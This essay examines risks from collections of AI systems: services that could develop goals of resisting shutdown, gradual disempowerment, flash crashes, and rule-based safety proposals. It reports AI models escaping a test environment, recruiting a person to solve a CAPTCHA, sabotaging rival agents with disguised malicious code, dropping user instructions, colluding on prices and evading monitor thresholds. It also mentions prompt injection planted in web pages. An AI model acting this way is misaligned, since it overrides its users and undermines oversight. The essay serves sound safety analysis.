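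Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped to solve problems such as cancer and global poverty. They would use an AI adviser much as drivers use Google Maps, usually following its directions but checking that the road isn't closed. Ngo answered that such people would resemble a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. Shah thought even that would be significant control, because boards have power over executives. But a board has to be able to tell when something has gone wrong, and Gwern's chess players lost that ability well before they lost the right to choose the moves.

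In Ngo's summary of the objection to Drexler, powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining services for new tasks would take an overseer, a service that understands the world broadly and assigns work to the others. It would probably need to run for as long as the longest project it managed. If the overseer had its own goal, it could use every other service to pursue that goal.

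If the city's overseer were arranging a single transformer repair, its job would end when the fan was running. If the city found it useful and told it to "keep power cheap and reliable", with no end date, its job would never end. It would then have reasons to prevent its own shutdown and to acquire a power station. It could pursue both goals by giving small tasks to the repair and buying services, each of which would still meet Drexler's definition.

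Shah replied that bounded services could together do the overseer's work, and Ngo expected Drexler to say the same. Ngo and Shah agreed that the dispute then depends on how well complex tasks can be divided. Drexler had answered Soares's cancer example in the report, but Soares later told him that he did not expect such a division to work. Soares thought that either the separate systems would lack what matters most in intelligence, or one of them would have enough of it that developers would still face the whole problem of giving a powerful AI safe goals.

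Drexler expects developers to notice harmful arrangements of services and avoid them, because small failures usually come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. That is reasonable when failures are easy to recognize, but a company that gradually stops asking its executives for approval may see only rising profits.

This route would defeat the safety case, because the collection would become the kind of agent it was supposed to replace. In Ngo's version, however, people still give the system its open-ended goal, so they could refuse to. It would be harder to prevent a collection from developing a goal that nobody gave it, but that could happen only if groups can have goals that their members lack.

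### A long task could produce a long-term goal

Drexler's case also fails if a single service acquires a long-term goal during training. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Shah worried that powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment would find a system that plans far ahead, because such planning scores well there. Such a system is sometimes called an inner optimiser, meaning an optimiser that was itself produced by optimisation. Its goal might match the developers' score during training but differ from it afterwards.

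Ngo finds this likely partly because evolution, a largely blind search, produced intelligent individuals with open-ended goals. Many researchers hope to reach general AI by training agents in simulated worlds, which is more like evolution than careful design. But evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, while developers mostly reward systems for being useful, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks.

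Drexler gives several reasons to doubt that services would turn into an agent. Learning a wide range of skills does not by itself produce life goals like a person's. In most systems, the algorithm that does the learning also takes no actions, and the trained system no longer learns from the actions it takes. If researchers came close to building a dangerous general learner, they could go back to an earlier saved version and train again, this time selecting for the shortest program that could still learn the required skills. Drexler expects such a program to have no room for the facts about the world that it would need to plan a takeover. A program can learn to play Go, for example, without any information that Go is a game.

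Shah thought that separating learning from use did not address the main worry. A trained system can still make plans if it has somewhere to store them. It could decide that a pandemic would help it seize power, read genetics textbooks until it was confident, and only then act, without having to learn from failed attempts. Drexler's shortest program has a similar limit. Once developers train it for a job that requires knowledge of people and politics, it will acquire that knowledge again.

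Optimisation would preserve long-term planning in a service built for long tasks, because planning is part of the work and raises the score. Drexler's strongest reply, that optimisation removes whatever a task does not need, therefore applies only to short tasks, where long-term planning wastes computing and lowers the score. Even on a bounded task, a service might seize extra resources. Ngo asked Shah whether it would do so if they helped with the task. Shah said it would, and that the hope was that it could not seize and use very much before its time ran out.

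That hope weakens as the service is given more time. A service with ten years to rebuild the city's whole grid could acquire several power stations, and being switched off in the third year would ruin its score. Drexler would divide the ten-year project into smaller jobs, with human review between them. This is safer if the divided project can compete with the undivided one.

Recent writers rely more on how trained models have already behaved. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers want this because customers do. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. These cases show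 that a model can go beyond the expected means of finishing a job, but not that it has a goal that outlasts the job. Both models were also general-purpose language models rather than narrow systems.

Dividing a system into parts may not make such a goal easier to find. A comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* quotes a 2017 prediction by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about a company trying to teach a research AI to obey orders safely. The predicted AI consists of several neural networks, but nobody can read its preferences because one network acts on a picture of the world that others have built. Some employees work on a safer but much less powerful version. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's prediction was proving more accurate than Drexler's model.

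If a service developed a long-term goal, its safety case would fail, because its developers would believe they had built something bounded. The risk is greatest for services that manage long projects and need to understand people. Training is unlikely to produce a long-term planner in a battery service that starts afresh every morning and can only charge or discharge, and such a planner could do little with those two actions.

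## The case that catastrophe needs no planner

A battery service that starts afresh every morning may be harmless by itself, but thousands of such services could still do great harm together. Some researchers therefore think that focusing on whether services would turn into an agent leaves out much of the danger, and that coherence, the degree to which a system's actions fit together as the pursuit of one stable aim, is the wrong test. People cause traffic jams, bank runs and overfishing without anyone wanting them, and AI systems that act faster and on a larger scale might cause a catastrophe in the same way.

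Drexler accepts that a society of AI services may drift as economies do, so the disagreement is about how far it could drift and whether people could reverse it. Some accounts describe a loss of control that takes years, while others describe a fault that spreads through connected systems in minutes.

### Getting what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential version of this case, in which catastrophe comes slowly, in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work, but it has no similar way to find out which messages help Bob learn whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. Machine learning can try vast numbers of strategies, so it helps much more with persuading Bob than with informing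 him. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between being wealthy on paper and controlling resources.

People have always managed large organisations with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. When a proxy misleads them, they notice and repair it. Christiano expects this to work for a while with AI too. But as the world becomes more complex, he expects the repairs to become too difficult for human reasoning, so people will hand them to systems that also pursue measurable goals. In his account, companies that started by pleasing customers end up manipulating them, and investors who want to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have improved it.

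The city's repair service could fail this way without having a goal that lasts beyond a day. Suppose its firm scores it on how few customers complain. It learns to send crews first to the people who complain most, so complaints fall while equipment wears out in districts where people complain less. The engineers notice and add an audit of the equipment. When the audits become too much work, they buy an auditing service, whose maker scores it on how rarely anyone disputes its findings. Both services finish their tasks by midnight every day, but the engineers know a little less about the grid's condition each month.

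Christiano doubts that everyone would agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and they could reasonably argue that the AI systems' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily.

It is less clear how much of the danger comes from this process alone. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano said that AI systems in this slow phase would probably not be killing anyone, and that videos of their work would still look fine to the people rating them. The phase might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force. The essay's second part covers that takeover, which involves agents that seek influence for themselves. The slow part describes a loss of control without any such agents, but Christiano did not expect the loss of control to end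 there. He also thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Competition that works whoever takes part

Christiano's story depends on what AI systems are scored on. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES report, put more weight on competition between the people who use them. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explained that the structure of a market can account for such an outcome better than the choices of particular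 firms.

Critch's main example is the "production web". Software companies release an AI assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find it can do most of their job. Firms that automate management make deals faster, so their rivals have to automate too. The most automated firms, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to argue in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

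Critch then varies the story. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the new firms, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition removes whoever is slower. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat correcting a room's temperature. He prefers not to call the process an agent because he thinks that would only cause confusion.

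A small calculation shows how firms can end up somewhere that none of them wants. Ten firms each have a person who checks the AI system's decisions. A firm that removes its check gains 5, because it can act faster, but each removal makes the shared market less stable and costs every firm 1, including the firm that did it. If k other firms have already removed their checks, a firm that keeps its own ends with −k, and a firm that removes it ends with

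5 − (k + 1) = 4 − k

Each firm therefore gains 4 by removing the check, whatever the others do. Once all ten have removed it, each has gained 5 and lost 10, leaving it 5 worse off than at the start. A firm that then restores the check falls from −5 to −9. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI systems, which could be as narrow as the city's forecasting service and do exactly what their owners asked.

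The example leaves out most of what firms do, such as making agreements, suing one another and lobbying for rules. It also assumes that a firm always gains by removing a check. If its unchecked system made an expensive mistake, the firm itself might lose more than 5, and self-interest would then lead it to keep the check. Critch's story depends on a long run of cases in which human involvement costs the firm more than it saves.

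### Institutions that no longer need people

The production web ends with an economy that has no use for people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why that could matter well before anyone runs short of water. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work. They consider this dependence the more important protection, but easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

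A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper points to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less. Ideologies have also depended on people. One that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. When the paper appeared, wages had made up about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

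These institutions might not keep one another in check. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and companies could spend their growing profits on influencing that government, as tobacco companies did for decades.

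The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even the milder form would be a catastrophe, but only if it lasted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) stresses this condition and distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will never recover what they lost. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so a measured fall in human decision-making would not prove that disempowerment had begun.

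This requires machines that can do almost every job better or more cheaply than people, which is what "comprehensive" means in Drexler's model, but it doesn't require a general agent. A complete set of obedient services would make people economically unnecessary just as surely as one superintelligent worker would. The city's five services would not, because people would still do nearly all other work. However, no country has yet tried to run without its citizens' work, and the case rests on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives.

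### Accidents that outrun the people in charge

An accident may leave people only seconds to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would leave them years to object. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. He expected the worst trouble in systems that have complex interactions and are also tightly coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows quickly from another, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely affects the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand.

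His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Pumps that fed water to the cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their lines closed. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close again, and a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators, misled about what was happening, cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Each fault was small, and the plant's designers had prepared for most of them separately.

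A power grid can fail without even that much bad luck. Suppose five lines bring 600 megawatts into a city, 120 on each, and each line has a protection service that disconnects it if the load goes above 140. A falling tree knocks out one line. The other four now carry 150 megawatts each, so all four services disconnect their lines and the city loses power, even though each service correctly protected its own line. An engineer could prevent the blackout by cutting off a few districts, but only by acting before the services do.

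Perrow noticed that safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. Critch suggests that tight coupling also tends to spread, because people often fix the problems it causes by connecting things more tightly. Some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents, which suggests that Perrow's accidents are less inevitable than his title implies. Critch, following the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, thinks AI developers should learn from these organisations.

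The clearest case involving automated systems happened on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs what happened. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program's target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

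High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Many firms' programs then stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. Some shares sold for a penny because hardly any buyers were left, and a few sold for 100,000 dollars.

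The futures stopped falling after a circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. By three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to market manipulation in 2016. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash, but even if they contributed a good deal, he had not planned a crash of that size.

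The trading programs are better evidence about narrow services than most experiments with today's AI agents, because they could do little except buy and sell, belonged to competing firms and had nothing directing them as a group. They still produced a sudden failure that none of their owners wanted. Recovery was possible because people could halt the market and cancel the worst trades, but nobody could reverse a missile strike or the destruction of an electrical transformer that way.

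Critch imagines a "flash war" in which two countries each build an automatic system to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have, and one of the systems malfunctions and starts a war. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the war still happens because they have publicly promised to retaliate and see only what the faulty system shows them. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, but Critch thinks the policy of answering threats with bigger threats is also to blame.

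### Agents in a shared queue and on a shared server

AI systems more capable than the trading programs of 2010, which followed fixed rules, may also fail to notice a growing problem and stop. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company asked AI agents to manage queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote small programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

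This is a small version of the ten firms' problem. An agent that asks more often has a better chance of being served, whatever the others do, but when all of them ask more often, hardly any are served. The agents were general-purpose language models, but the result probably carries over to narrow systems, because a much simpler program that retries at once could flood a queue just as well. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, though it says that success would depend on their instructions and on the model's tendency to cooperate.

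In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language, and each started with no information about the others. The company had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran the test 120 times for each model and observed each run for four hours.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down a competitor's work. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. Nobody had asked for this, and each agent was only trying to finish its own assignment.

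The endings varied greatly by model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only when all three agents agreed to settle. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The losers accepted the result, which settled the fight, but they had dropped their users' instructions without permission.

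Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Agents running Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, sometimes locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly. An hour-long conflict does little lasting damage on an office server, but an hour could be too long on a power grid. The flooded queue is more relevant to narrow services than the sabotage is, since a battery controller cannot write malware. Two controllers with opposite instructions could still undo each other's work all night, one charging a battery while the other emptied it.

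### Are these ordinary side effects?

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision. Governments routinely deal with externalities by taxing pollution, limiting catches of fish or making firms pay for damage. If each of the ten firms faced a fee of more than 4 for removing a check, it would do better to keep it. A regulator could also require the check. On this view, the production web describes a failure of regulation, and societies already know a good deal about avoiding such failures.

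The firms might not need a government. If six of the ten signed a binding contract to keep their checks and the other four removed theirs, the six would each end at −4, better than the −5 each firm gets when all ten remove their checks. But the four outsiders would get 1 each, so every firm would rather be outside the agreement than in it. That makes such a contract hard to start, though still possible.

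Critch doubts the law would work so smoothly here. American competition law looks mainly at whether consumers pay too much, and the production web sells them very good products cheaply. In the version with active governments, each country fears losing business to the others. Kulveit and colleagues add that a rule is more tempting to evade the more profit it costs, so they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. But Critch also cites research on industries where competition raised safety standards, and in principle a country with a large market can require human checks from any company that wants to sell there.

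The objection works best for harms that people can see, measure and trace to someone. Regulators could have charged for most of the 2.4 million job requests, and stock exchanges changed their rules after 2010. The objection is weaker when the harm is the loss of the ability to regulate. A government that relied on AI systems to draft its laws, and on taxes from the companies that ran them, would find it hard to set such a fee.

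### Would loyal AI systems help people coordinate?

Christiano was sceptical of the production web even though his own story resembles it. In an exchange with Critch after the stories appeared, he asked how a firm could stop benefiting its shareholders if every AI system inside it was trying to benefit them. A loyal AI chief executive would tell the board that the company was heading for disaster and help it negotiate with the other firms. Christiano would consider a system that kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wanted a clear case of misalignment, meaning that the system does not pursue what its users want. On this view, Critch's story would be about the familiar problem of building AI systems that do what people want, and solving that problem would remove most of the danger.

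Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees. At first the AI executive regularly checks its plans with the board, but this slows the company down, so the board tells it to check less often. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. All the boards wish the others would stop. If each decision kept 99.99 per cent of what the board cared about and the losses multiplied, about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions. The assumption that the losses multiply is doubtful, because a board that reviews results once a year can correct many errors before they build up.

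They also disagreed about how fast firms and people who care about something besides growth lose ground to competitors. Christiano thought this happened very slowly. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, and most owners reinvest 99 per cent while one family reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest. By the time the whole economy is 10,000 times larger, the family's share of it has fallen by only about a third. Critch replied that the danger came earlier, while companies and countries were still racing to automate, and that a small advantage could then be enough to make everyone copy the most ruthless competitor.

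*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique published online in 2025, extends Christiano's argument. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. People would still own companies after their wages disappeared, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming, and there would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. The critique's rough guess is that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

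It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and badly informed, and a well-aligned system might give them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. This is a fair challenge to any measure that only counts how many decisions people make, but it offers less reassurance that people could change course later if the system turned out to be wrong.

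Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because society can drift even if every system follows its instructions. Most AI systems would work for companies and states, and a perfectly loyal system makes its owner better at whatever the owner is already doing. In the ten-firm example, an honest adviser would have to tell each firm that it gains 4 by removing its check. The adviser could also propose a contract, but that would help only if the firm wanted one.

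Christiano's reply is strongest when the danger is large and close and only a few people need to agree. It is weaker for slow scenarios in which thousands of organisations each make small concessions. The critique ends with an attempt at the best case for gradual disempowerment, which turned out to be more convincing than expected. In that version, the AI systems do not seek power but are not fully honest, and people come to prefer ones that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who insist on the truth become an unpopular minority whose share of the economy shrinks.

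According to the critique, this halfway state is likely to be unstable. Millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment for years, so they would either make real progress or turn out to be bad enough to cause a more familiar disaster. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman similarly told Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo earlier damage.

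### Would people notice in time?

Unlike a sudden seizure of power, which leaves no time to learn, a process that takes years gives people a chance to see it and object. The 2025 critique concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem far better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help.

In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that stories of slow catastrophe leave out society's response. In his reading, they contain many effects that reinforce one another and none that counteract them, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue, organise, strike and change their laws, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank, and a widespread belief that AI will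 take everyone's power could start a political conflict long before it came true. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a useful correction, but it overstates how passive people are in these stories. Christiano expects large popular movements for reform, though he thinks they will be poorly aimed. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight and ways to measure how much influence people have lost. Jedlička also does not claim that resistance would end well. A society that fought over AI might slow it down safely, or might hand its army to machines to win.

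Loss of control may be hardest to notice in armed forces, where noticing it matters most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that they could lose control through small steps that nobody detects until they have given up their authority. It suggests following the same organisations over many years, but notes that researchers still lack a clear definition of what to measure.

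People might also notice what is happening but no longer be able to act. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared a society that had delegated its work to AI with one that had taken on 100 billion new employees. Those employees would together be far more powerful than the humans, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing the change. The comparison depends on the workers having preferences of their own, which narrow services may not have. With narrow services, the obstacle would be that people had lost the skills to take over, like the engineers in the city who had forgotten how to run the grid by hand.

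Estimates of the overall risk are personal guesses. In 2021 Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until people died out. He gave a takeover by a single system at most about a 3 per cent chance. By 2024, according to Kulveit and colleagues, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50 per cent.

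## The case that safety depends on the rules between systems

In the example of the ten firms, a fee of more than 4 for removing a human check was enough to make every firm keep it, even though the firms and their AI systems stayed the same. Some researchers think the safety of any collection of AI systems similarly depends on how its members are allowed to communicate, trade and pass work to one another, and that no collection is safe or dangerous in itself.

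Tomašev and colleagues make the fullest case for this position in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system, which its developer can test before release. Nobody can test a network that way if its parts belong to many firms and new ones join every week.

### General ability without a general system

Under the paper's patchwork AGI hypothesis, an agent that cannot do part of a task passes it to one that can, or buys the missing skill. With enough agents, the network as a whole would have general ability, like Drexler's collection of services.

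Tomašev and colleagues' argument is mainly economic. The most capable models cost more than most jobs are worth, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers then compete to supply specialised agents, and much of the progress goes into software that sends each job to the right agent. They expect some of this to last even if the best models become much cheaper, because a specialised model could still cost slightly less. This part of the argument is weaker, since a firm might pay slightly more to avoid choosing and checking another supplier.

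How soon a patchwork could form depends on how easy it is to connect agents. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier. If connecting agents took almost no effort, the network could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards. A patchwork might also form suddenly if someone released an orchestrator that got more out of existing agents. A network that included people would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired them only for narrow expert or physical jobs. The city's repair service already books human crews, though engineers set its objectives.

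A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. Overseers would track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", which are stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. Heavy data traffic alone is weak evidence of general ability, because the city's forecasting and bidding services could exchange data all day and still only be able to buy power.

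According to the paper, a network also has an advantage because people can record and regulate the messages and payments that pass between agents, whereas they cannot reliably read a single system's reasoning. This argument resembles Drexler's case for separate services, except that Drexler relied heavily on bounded tasks and the paper relies on rules. The advantage shrinks if agents can hide one message inside another.

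### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Rules have to suit the failure they are meant to prevent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

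Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result, such as overfishing, that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and where only two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent. This is the most useful of the three cases for judging narrow services, because a petrol-pricing program only sets prices.

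Fixing one failure can cause another. Two battery firms might need a shared channel to avoid charging at the same moment and overloading a line, but they could also use it to agree on a high evening price. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents would be better at pursuing aims that clash with what people want.

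### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence because they assume any single measure will sometimes fail. The first is the design of the market where agents deal with one another. The second is a minimum standard for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop both the agent and any work it has handed to others. In the third, automated monitors and independent human overseers watch the whole network, and testers keep attacking it to find weaknesses. The fourth is external regulation through law, insurance and international agreements.

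The market layer builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. The city could set up such a market for its five electricity services.

Insulation would control everything that enters or leaves the market. The buying service would receive suppliers' prices through a checked connection instead of browsing their websites, where someone might have planted text telling an AI to order a thousand fans. Barriers inside the market would stop the forecasting service from switching batteries on and off. These barriers are meant to keep an attack or a dangerous new ability from spreading.

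Every agent would also need an identity tied to a legal owner. Without one, a firm whose battery service had been banned for cheating could return under another name.

A reputation system would record how each agent had behaved and exclude those that broke trust. Agents could also put down a deposit that they would lose if misconduct were proven. A battery service that sold 60 megawatts and delivered 40 would soon have no buyers. But a reputation system only punishes harm that somebody notices, so the repair service that learned to neglect quiet districts could keep an excellent score for years.

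Limits on speed would prevent floods of requests like the one in Anthropic's queue experiment. One way to slow traffic is to charge for each message. At a fee of a tenth of a cent, a repair service that sends 200 messages a day would pay 20 cents, while a program that sends 30 a second all day would pay about $2,600. Slower traffic would also give people more time to notice a fault before it spread.

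When monitors detected unusual activity, circuit breakers would first slow one part of the market and, in an emergency, stop everything nonessential. A five-second pause helped end the 2010 crash. An electricity market would also need a fallback, such as running the last schedule the engineers had approved, because the city still uses 640 megawatts while trading is frozen. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so they want some thresholds to be secret and to change over time.

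Liability rules deal with harm that no single agent caused. If a poor forecast, a late bid and a half-empty battery together black out a hospital, each firm involved could blame the other two. One proposal is to follow company law, which holds a firm responsible as a whole for what its employees do together. Insurers would then charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Company law is harder to apply here, because a company has registered members and a bank account, whereas a court would first have to decide which of the city's services formed the group.

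### Institutions for AI agents

Several groups turned this programme into more detailed proposals in 2026. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour. They warn that a model may develop unintended goals, a risk Shah also raised, or ignore safety instructions that get in its way. Agents that each behave well alone may also drift into collusion once they interact.

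One proposed remedy is a "governance graph", a map of the official states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. For example, an agent might go from active to warned, then to fined and suspended, with a route back after good behaviour. The map is public, so an agent can work out the penalty for a violation in advance.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which such penalties should deter collusion:

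pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If two battery firms gain $10,000 from colluding for a day and the regulator catches them one time in four, the penalty has to be at least $40,000.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing power as a constitution does. One branch sets the terms of a task, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before anything irreversible happens. Ruan works for the foundation developing the blockchain on which the scheme would run. The paper illustrates the scheme with a design for cross-border payments, which is much weaker evidence than a test on working agents.

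### What happened when researchers tried such rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph in a simulated market with two products and two firms, each run by a language model. The firms chose how much of each product to make in each round. They could collude without communicating, by each leaving a different product to the other. The researchers compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and an enforced ban, with 90 runs of each. In the enforced version, a simple program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and occasional suspensions.

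Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with enforcement. With one model, GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion was higher under the written ban than with no rules. The large drop under enforcement may overstate how well it works, because the program fined firms for the same patterns of specialisation and market share that the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms that colluded in another way might have escaped both the fines and the measurement.

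In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of rules in a market of 18 agents. Each agent made one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Across 200 rounds, the researchers introduced as many as 16 programs that always cheated and totaled the benefit to the average honest agent.

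When agents could communicate freely but had no other rules, the total was 1,209. It rose to 1,556 when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which made cheating impossible if both sides used it. Letting agents drop bad partners gave 1,352, and a regulator with escalating fines gave 1,288. The other four rules gave lower totals than communication alone. Contracts gave 1,130 and public reputation scores 1,105. A complaints court gave 852, partly because agents avoided its filing fee, and a system in which agents paid to punish one another gave 685.

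Each figure comes from one run, so the order in the middle of the ranking may be due to chance. In a later test, the researchers replaced the simple cheats with deliberate saboteurs. The first version of these saboteurs raised the honest agents' total by 14 per cent. The researchers think the total rose because the saboteurs added trade, but variation between runs could also explain it. The strongest sabotage lowered the total by 13 per cent, but the market kept working.

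*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) also found that preventing harm worked better than punishing it. The study put ten agents, all running a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, threaten and punch. The researchers helped design the protocol they were testing, but registered their plans in advance and published all 79 main runs.

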